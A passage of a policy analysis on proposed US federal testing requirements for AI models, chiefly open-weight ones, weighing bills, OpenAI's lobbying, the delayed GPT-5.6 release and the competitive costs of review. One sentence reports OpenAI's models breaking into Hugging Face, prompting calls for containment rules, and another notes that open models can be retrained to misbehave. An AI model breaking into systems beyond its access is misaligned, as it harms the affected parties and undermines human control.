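The bill that comes closest to compulsory government testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Reason (2025) reported that developers of advanced models would have to submit them to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. The department would have 90 days to set up the program, and violators would pay at least $1 million per day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal said the bill would put a federal entity "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, which is a much wider remit than CAISI's. If the department could withhold approval, the bill would create the licensing system that open-weight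 developers have feared since 2024.

In August 2026, five Democratic senators questioned how the administration was using its existing powers. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they asked for the standards officials use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and for the legal basis of such restrictions. They called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable," MeriTalk reported. One of the five, Mark Warner, had included safety testing before release in a package of bills he announced on July 21, according to Settra in *The Framework Podcast* (2026).

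By September, other senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft resembles SB 1047 in requiring reasonable care, but adds a power to stop a release. An open-weight developer would need to know whether "reasonable steps" include guarding against later modifications, which was the hardest question in the California dispute.

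In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups asked for something stricter than the FRONTIER Act (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government to set binding safety standards itself, independent audits to be compulsory, and states to have the right to go further than Congress.

### OpenAI's request, and what other developers think

On September 9 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports and compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Six days later its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent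 audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

OpenAI's request for a testing gate went further than the FRONTIER Act, because a gate implies that a model must pass the tests before anyone outside the company can use it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for compulsory tests in July. For open-weight models, though, an alignment test is probably less informative than a test of dangerous abilities, since anyone who downloads a well-behaved model can train it to behave badly.

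OpenAI's position shows that a company that publishes some open weights can support compulsory assessment, but OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models. Stanciuc also cautions that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The July letter against banning open weights came out the day after the FRONTIER Act, but its opposition to "premature restrictions" does not show what Nvidia, Meta or the other signatories think of the bill.

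### Encouraging open weights

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a "safe harbor" from antitrust law for the leading laboratories, which want it so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

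The safe harbor would make a successful evaluation a condition of each release, combining testing and more open weights in one policy. Its weakness is that the schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a model on time. It would also do little for a company that already publishes all its weights and has no need to coordinate with competitors.

Congress has also considered a bill, reported in September, that would encourage the adoption of American open models and publicize the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicizing those risks would require someone to test the Chinese models, which CAISI already does.

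### Two developers with the same model

Suppose a start-up and a technology giant each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the models are equally good at hacking. Over three years, the start-up has spent $400 million on AI and earned $20 million, while the giant has spent $15 billion and earned $30 billion. Both plan to publish their weights next month, when all of the FRONTIER Act's deadlines will have passed.

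Under the FRONTIER Act, the start-up would publish a short report by the day it uploaded the model and report any serious incident it learned of later. The large company would already have registered, published a framework and hired an auditor and a licensed verifier. It would have to assess the model under its framework and publish the results with the weights, with redactions where the law allows. Neither company would have to show the model to the government.

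As Reason describes S. 2938, both the start-up and the giant would have to submit to testing and wait for approval if their models exceeded the bill's threshold. The minimum fine would add up to the start-up's three years of revenue in 20 days. The Senate negotiators' draft might let the government block either release, but it is unclear whether it would cover the start-up. OpenAI's proposal depends on a model's capabilities, so the two models would probably face the same requirements before release. The Manhattan Institute's terms would bind only a company that claimed the safe harbor, and the giant has more reason to claim it. The bill to promote American models, as reported, covers adoption and publicity and places no duties on either developer.

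The example shows why exemptions based on developer size are awkward for open weights. A closed start-up with few customers can do limited damage, but once weights are online, attackers can use them regardless of the developer's revenue. Exempting the start-up makes sense as a way to limit its costs, but it makes sense as a judgment about risk only if small developers cannot build dangerous models, which becomes less certain every year as training costs fall.

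### Where the bills stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, we found no public report that either chamber had passed any of these measures. The table gives the latest reported step for each.

| Measure | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Referred to two House committees on July 23, 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025 |
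| Warner's package | Unveiled on July 21, 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Bill to promote American open models | Advancing in Congress in early September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act had not moved beyond that referral by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of its cosponsors, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

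Hawley and Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill, presumably S. 2938, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 24 that a separate Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for some AI companies. But Trump opposed regulation and Congress had no consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

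Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even if the FRONTIER Act passed before then, large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors.

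## What testing and exemption do to competitiveness

People who warn that government testing would hurt competitiveness may mean several things. A review can take time and cost a developer money. A developer that refuses a review, or gets an exemption, may gain an advantage over competitors that accept one. Testing and exemption may also change how American companies fare against Chinese ones. These effects can work against each other. If a review delays a closed American model for a month, its developer loses sales, but some of those sales may go to an American open-weight developer.

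### What a 30-day wait costs

The June 2026 executive order gives officials up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. That wait matters more when competitors are catching up quickly. In July, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. Thirty days is about 14% to 25% of that lag.

The lower estimate came from 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The higher estimate came from simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI trusted the network results less because it had fewer networks than tasks. In December, it reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held.

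Other researchers have found different lags. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability and counted back from the day each open model's weights came out to the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high.

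| Estimate | Ability | Lag | 30 days as a share of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | 14–25% |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | 14–16% |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | 25% |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days | 47% |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days | 17% |

For a closed developer, the percentage is the share of its head start that it would lose. Suppose it finishes a model on March 1, and an equally good open-weight model will appear on July 1. If it launches at once, it has four months before customers can get something as good for free, but only three if it waits 30 days. This assumes the open-weight model's release date is fixed. A competitor that trains on the closed model's outputs would have to wait for the launch too, so the closed developer would lose less.

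An open-weight developer that already trails has no such head start. Waiting would add 30 days to its lag, and the harm would depend on which other models came out during that time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. A slightly weaker open model that was ready in mid-October could have led for a few weeks, but a 30-day wait would have delayed its release until after K3.1 Pro's. Amazon's Ergo came out on December 1 with a lower score than K3.1 Pro, so it had no lead to lose, but another month's wait would have reduced its sales.

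Falling prices give another way to estimate the cost of a delay. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. At a steady rate, that is a drop of about 19% a month (13^(−1/12) ≈ 0.81). A developer whose model could do a task for the market price of $1.00 when it was finished would face competitors charging about $0.81 a month later.

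The decline slows over time, though. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score fell 66% a quarter (about 30% a month) when AI had just reached that score, and 32% a quarter (about 12% a month) two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall decline, five- to tenfold a year, or 13% to 17% a month. The fastest rate seems the most relevant to a leading model, but such a model may have no equal to undercut it yet, in which case a month's delay loses its developer a month of charging a premium.

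Both calculations treat all 30 days as lost, which is probably too pessimistic, because 30 days is the maximum and a review can overlap with the developer's own safety work. If a company keeps training its next model during the review, each model will come out a month late, but the delay will not grow from one model to the next. The delay would grow if the review kept employees from using the new model in their own research, as some reports of the August framework suggested.

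The calculations also leave out the work of taking part in testing. A large laboratory can spare engineers to answer officials' questions, while a start-up with one model and little cash may have trouble paying its staff through an extra month. Falling prices hurt companies that sell access to a model, but they affect a developer that gives its weights away only if it also runs the model for customers or sells something else with it.

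### The delay of GPT-5.6

The clearest example of a delay at the government's request involves a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June 2026 the White House's cybersecurity and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" ability. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sam Altman told his staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer."

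OpenAI began the preview on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026).

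The wait between preview and public release was 13 days. That is 6% to 11% of UK AISI's lag, and at the average rate, the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 9% in that time. The wait is only a rough measure of how far the request set OpenAI back, because OpenAI had some paying customers during the preview and has not said when it would otherwise have launched.

Officials and OpenAI described the episode differently. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light." A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited access at the government's request and does not want the process to become "the long-term default." It argues that such limits keep the best tools from customers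 and from people defending computer networks.

OpenAI was objecting to the limits on who could use the model. It had already agreed to government testing, as had Anthropic and Google. All three have remained among the leaders in AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Raschka's index in December. Testing has therefore not stopped them from competing. It may still have set them back somewhat, since they were already ahead when they signed and can withstand a delay better than most companies.

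An open-weight developer could not copy OpenAI's preview exactly, because any of the 20 companies could leak the weights, but it could offer the model as a hosted service before releasing the weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the hosted service began, and Z.ai planned a two-week gap for GLM-5.3. If officials tested a model during a gap its developer had already planned, a 13-day review would add almost nothing to the wait, and a 30-day review would add two to three weeks.

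### What a developer gains by staying out

No open-weight developer is publicly known to have refused a particular government test, so there are no sales figures from before and after a refusal. One can still work out what a refusal or an exemption would be worth.

Suppose a review costs the developer C and brings it business worth V, while declining the review loses it business worth P. In a voluntary scheme, the developer can choose the better of taking part, which nets it V − C, and declining, which nets it −P. If the government exempts it and customers do not hold that against it, it nets zero. The exemption is therefore worth C − V or P, whichever is smaller.

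Suppose a review would cost a company $10 million and bring in $2 million of new contracts, while declining would lose it $3 million of federal business. The company would decline, so an exemption would save it $3 million, not the $10 million cost of the review. If the review would instead bring in $12 million, the company would prefer to take part, and being left out would cost it $2 million. This may be why the August exemption worried some of the developers it was supposed to help, who feared that customers would favor models that looked government-approved.

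An exempt developer can also gain if its competitors have to wait. If a review delayed every closed model by 30 days, an open-weight developer that kept its schedule would trail by 30 days less. Ergo would have trailed by 145 days instead of 175, which is still almost five months. The review would not slow Chinese open-weight developers, who are outside the American scheme and whose models are the closest substitutes for American open weights.

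The value of having been reviewed is the hardest of these to estimate. Lawyers at Skadden predicted that companies that stayed out of the framework would be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Reflection AI won its deal with the US national laboratories without any publicly known testing agreement, so an announced agreement is not always necessary for federal work. However, Reflection may have had its models tested privately, and an agreement might help in a closer competition.

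The government could make testing more valuable to developers by financially rewarding good results. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the government promise in advance to pay American developers for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also wants some agencies to prefer secure, capable American open-weight models when they buy AI. A good test result might then be worth more to an open-weight developer than to a closed one, since some open-weight laboratories say they have trouble raising capital for models they give away.

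### Chinese and American open weights

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model on Raschka's index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models, and therefore 84 days behind Kimi. A review that delayed Ergo by 30 days would have widened that 84-day gap by just over a third, which is a better argument for the exemption than the comparison with closed models. But American open-weight developers fell 84 days behind without any compulsory review, and the White House framework had exempted them since August, so most of the gap must have other causes.

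Adoption is harder to compare than ability. SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day by its own count, but that total does not separate Chinese models from American ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month, and that Meta had counted nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models by 2024. Downloads are an imprecise measure of use, because one person can download a model many times and a cloud company can serve thousands of customers from a single download. These figures show that American open models have had many users, but not which country is ahead now.

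Hedlin writes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese and that they are spreading in other countries. Price is probably part of the reason. UK AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. At Roodman and Bye's average rate of decline, prices take about a year and a half to fall that far. A customer who chose DeepSeek for its price would probably have made the same choice if the American model had come out a month earlier.

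A country's competitive position also depends on how well it can defend itself. If a closed American model reaches the public a month late while trusted partners use it to repair software, the developer loses sales but the country's networks become safer. The exemption for open-weight models removes that month, so it may help American companies sell more but leave American networks more exposed.

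Hedlin sees a diplomatic reason to want strong American open-weight models. If the United States proposed safety rules for open weights but had no models good enough for the rules to cover, China could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. The two governments could agree more easily if both had something to give up. This is a plausible argument for funding American open models, but it depends on the United States being willing to test them.

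### How bond markets reacted to releases

Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, used US bond yields, the returns investors get for lending, to look for signs that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. In theory, long-term yields rise when people have less reason to save, either because they expect to be much richer later or because they think a catastrophe may make saving pointless. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed.

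Björkegren added open-weight models, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. He followed yields from 15 business days before each release to 15 days after. Because many of these periods overlapped, he could not simply compare the yield at the start and end of each one. He estimated this equation instead:

change in yield on a day = effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + average trend + noise

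The effect on each day depends on how many days before or after the release it falls. Adding up these daily effects gives the total change associated with a typical open or closed release.

Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The statistical evidence for this difference was strong. The evidence for the rise around open releases was weaker, and in some checks Björkegren could not distinguish it from the ordinary trend. When he pooled all the releases, the effects roughly canceled out.

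He also tested explanations other than openness, but neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the best model at the time accounted for the difference. Among open models, he found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other developers. This makes it harder to use the study to show that markets reward American open weights in particular, although the sample is small and leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai.

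The direction of the change is also hard to interpret. Higher yields after an open release could mean that investors expect faster growth, expect many companies to borrow to build on the model, or see more risk of disaster. The result could also be a coincidence, if yields happened to be moving for other reasons when developers released open and closed models. Share prices are a more direct measure of who gains and loses. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of these differences were not statistically significant.

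Björkegren did not record which models a government had tested. The study also ends before the White House created its framework, so it cannot show how investors responded to the exemption.

### A mathematical model of withholding

Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that keeping a model private delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights, train its own model on the outputs of a hosted one, or use a foreign release. A small organization defending its network may have none of these options. Withholding the model could therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

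Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ. The probability that a group has found one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers need about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. He chose these rates to illustrate the argument and did not measure them.

With these rates, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year of withholding. After 30 days, 7.5% of attackers and 5.6% of defenders would have one. Commey's concern therefore applies much more to withholding a model indefinitely than to a review of up to 30 days. It also depends on defenders having fewer options than attackers. If the substitute is a free Chinese model, both groups can download it on the same day, unless the law or an employer forbids defenders from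 using it.

Withholding the weights also stops opportunistic attackers, who are unlikely to find a substitute on their own. Publishing the weights gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Commey separately counts the harm these attackers do, which can outweigh what defenders gain from publication.

He also considers giving selected defenders a model before everyone else, which is close to what the June order intended. This gives them a head start only if they have protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders need 30 days on average, with the same chance of finishing each day. In a 30-day window, they would succeed about 61% of the time. Doubling the window would raise this to about 82% but also double the commercial delay.

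The results rest on strong assumptions:

- The developer keeps to the release plan it announced.
- Each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant and does not depend on the other group's. A leak that reached everyone at once would break this assumption.
- A substitute is either adequate or useless, with nothing in between.
- Sophisticated attackers can remove any safeguards from open weights, so safeguards deter only casual misuse.
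- The person using the model supplies the size of the irreversible loss from publishing weights.

Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, and found that each was best for some set of input values. How often each policy was best depended heavily on the range of values he allowed. He includes the benefits of competition and local control, but only as another input to fill in. Policymakers can use his work to see what they need to measure, but not to determine whether a review helps or hurts American companies. The work also leaves out testing, so it doesn't cover the main thing a review is supposed to make possible, which is changing the release plan after finding a danger in the model.

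### Why a developer's stance is hard to study

Neither Björkegren nor Commey isolates the effect of a developer's stance on testing. Ideally, a researcher would compare the sales of two equally good models from similar companies, one that accepted a government test and one that refused. The companies that signed agreements with CAISI include the richest and most capable developers in the world. If they sell more than the others, the reason is much more likely to be their size and their models than the agreements.

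Outsiders often do not know a developer's stance, because companies can sign agreements or refuse tests in private. A stance can also be hard to classify. In June 2026, Meta had no agreement but said it wanted one, so one researcher might count it as a refuser and another as willing, and their results would differ.

Comparing open-weight developers before and after the August exemption would not isolate its effect on their competitiveness. The exemption applied to all of them at once, within weeks of the releases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, either of which could have taken customers from American models. Nobody can observe how the same companies would have done without the exemption, and the predictions about SB 1047 can't be checked for a similar reason.

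A capability threshold could make a better study possible. Researchers could compare models just above it, which would face a review, with otherwise similar models just below it. They could measure how soon each group reached the market and how many customers it won. But the American threshold is classified, and few companies train models near it. The government could still publish the dates on which it received each model and finished testing it, once the model was public. Outsiders could then measure how long the reviews take without learning anything about the tests.
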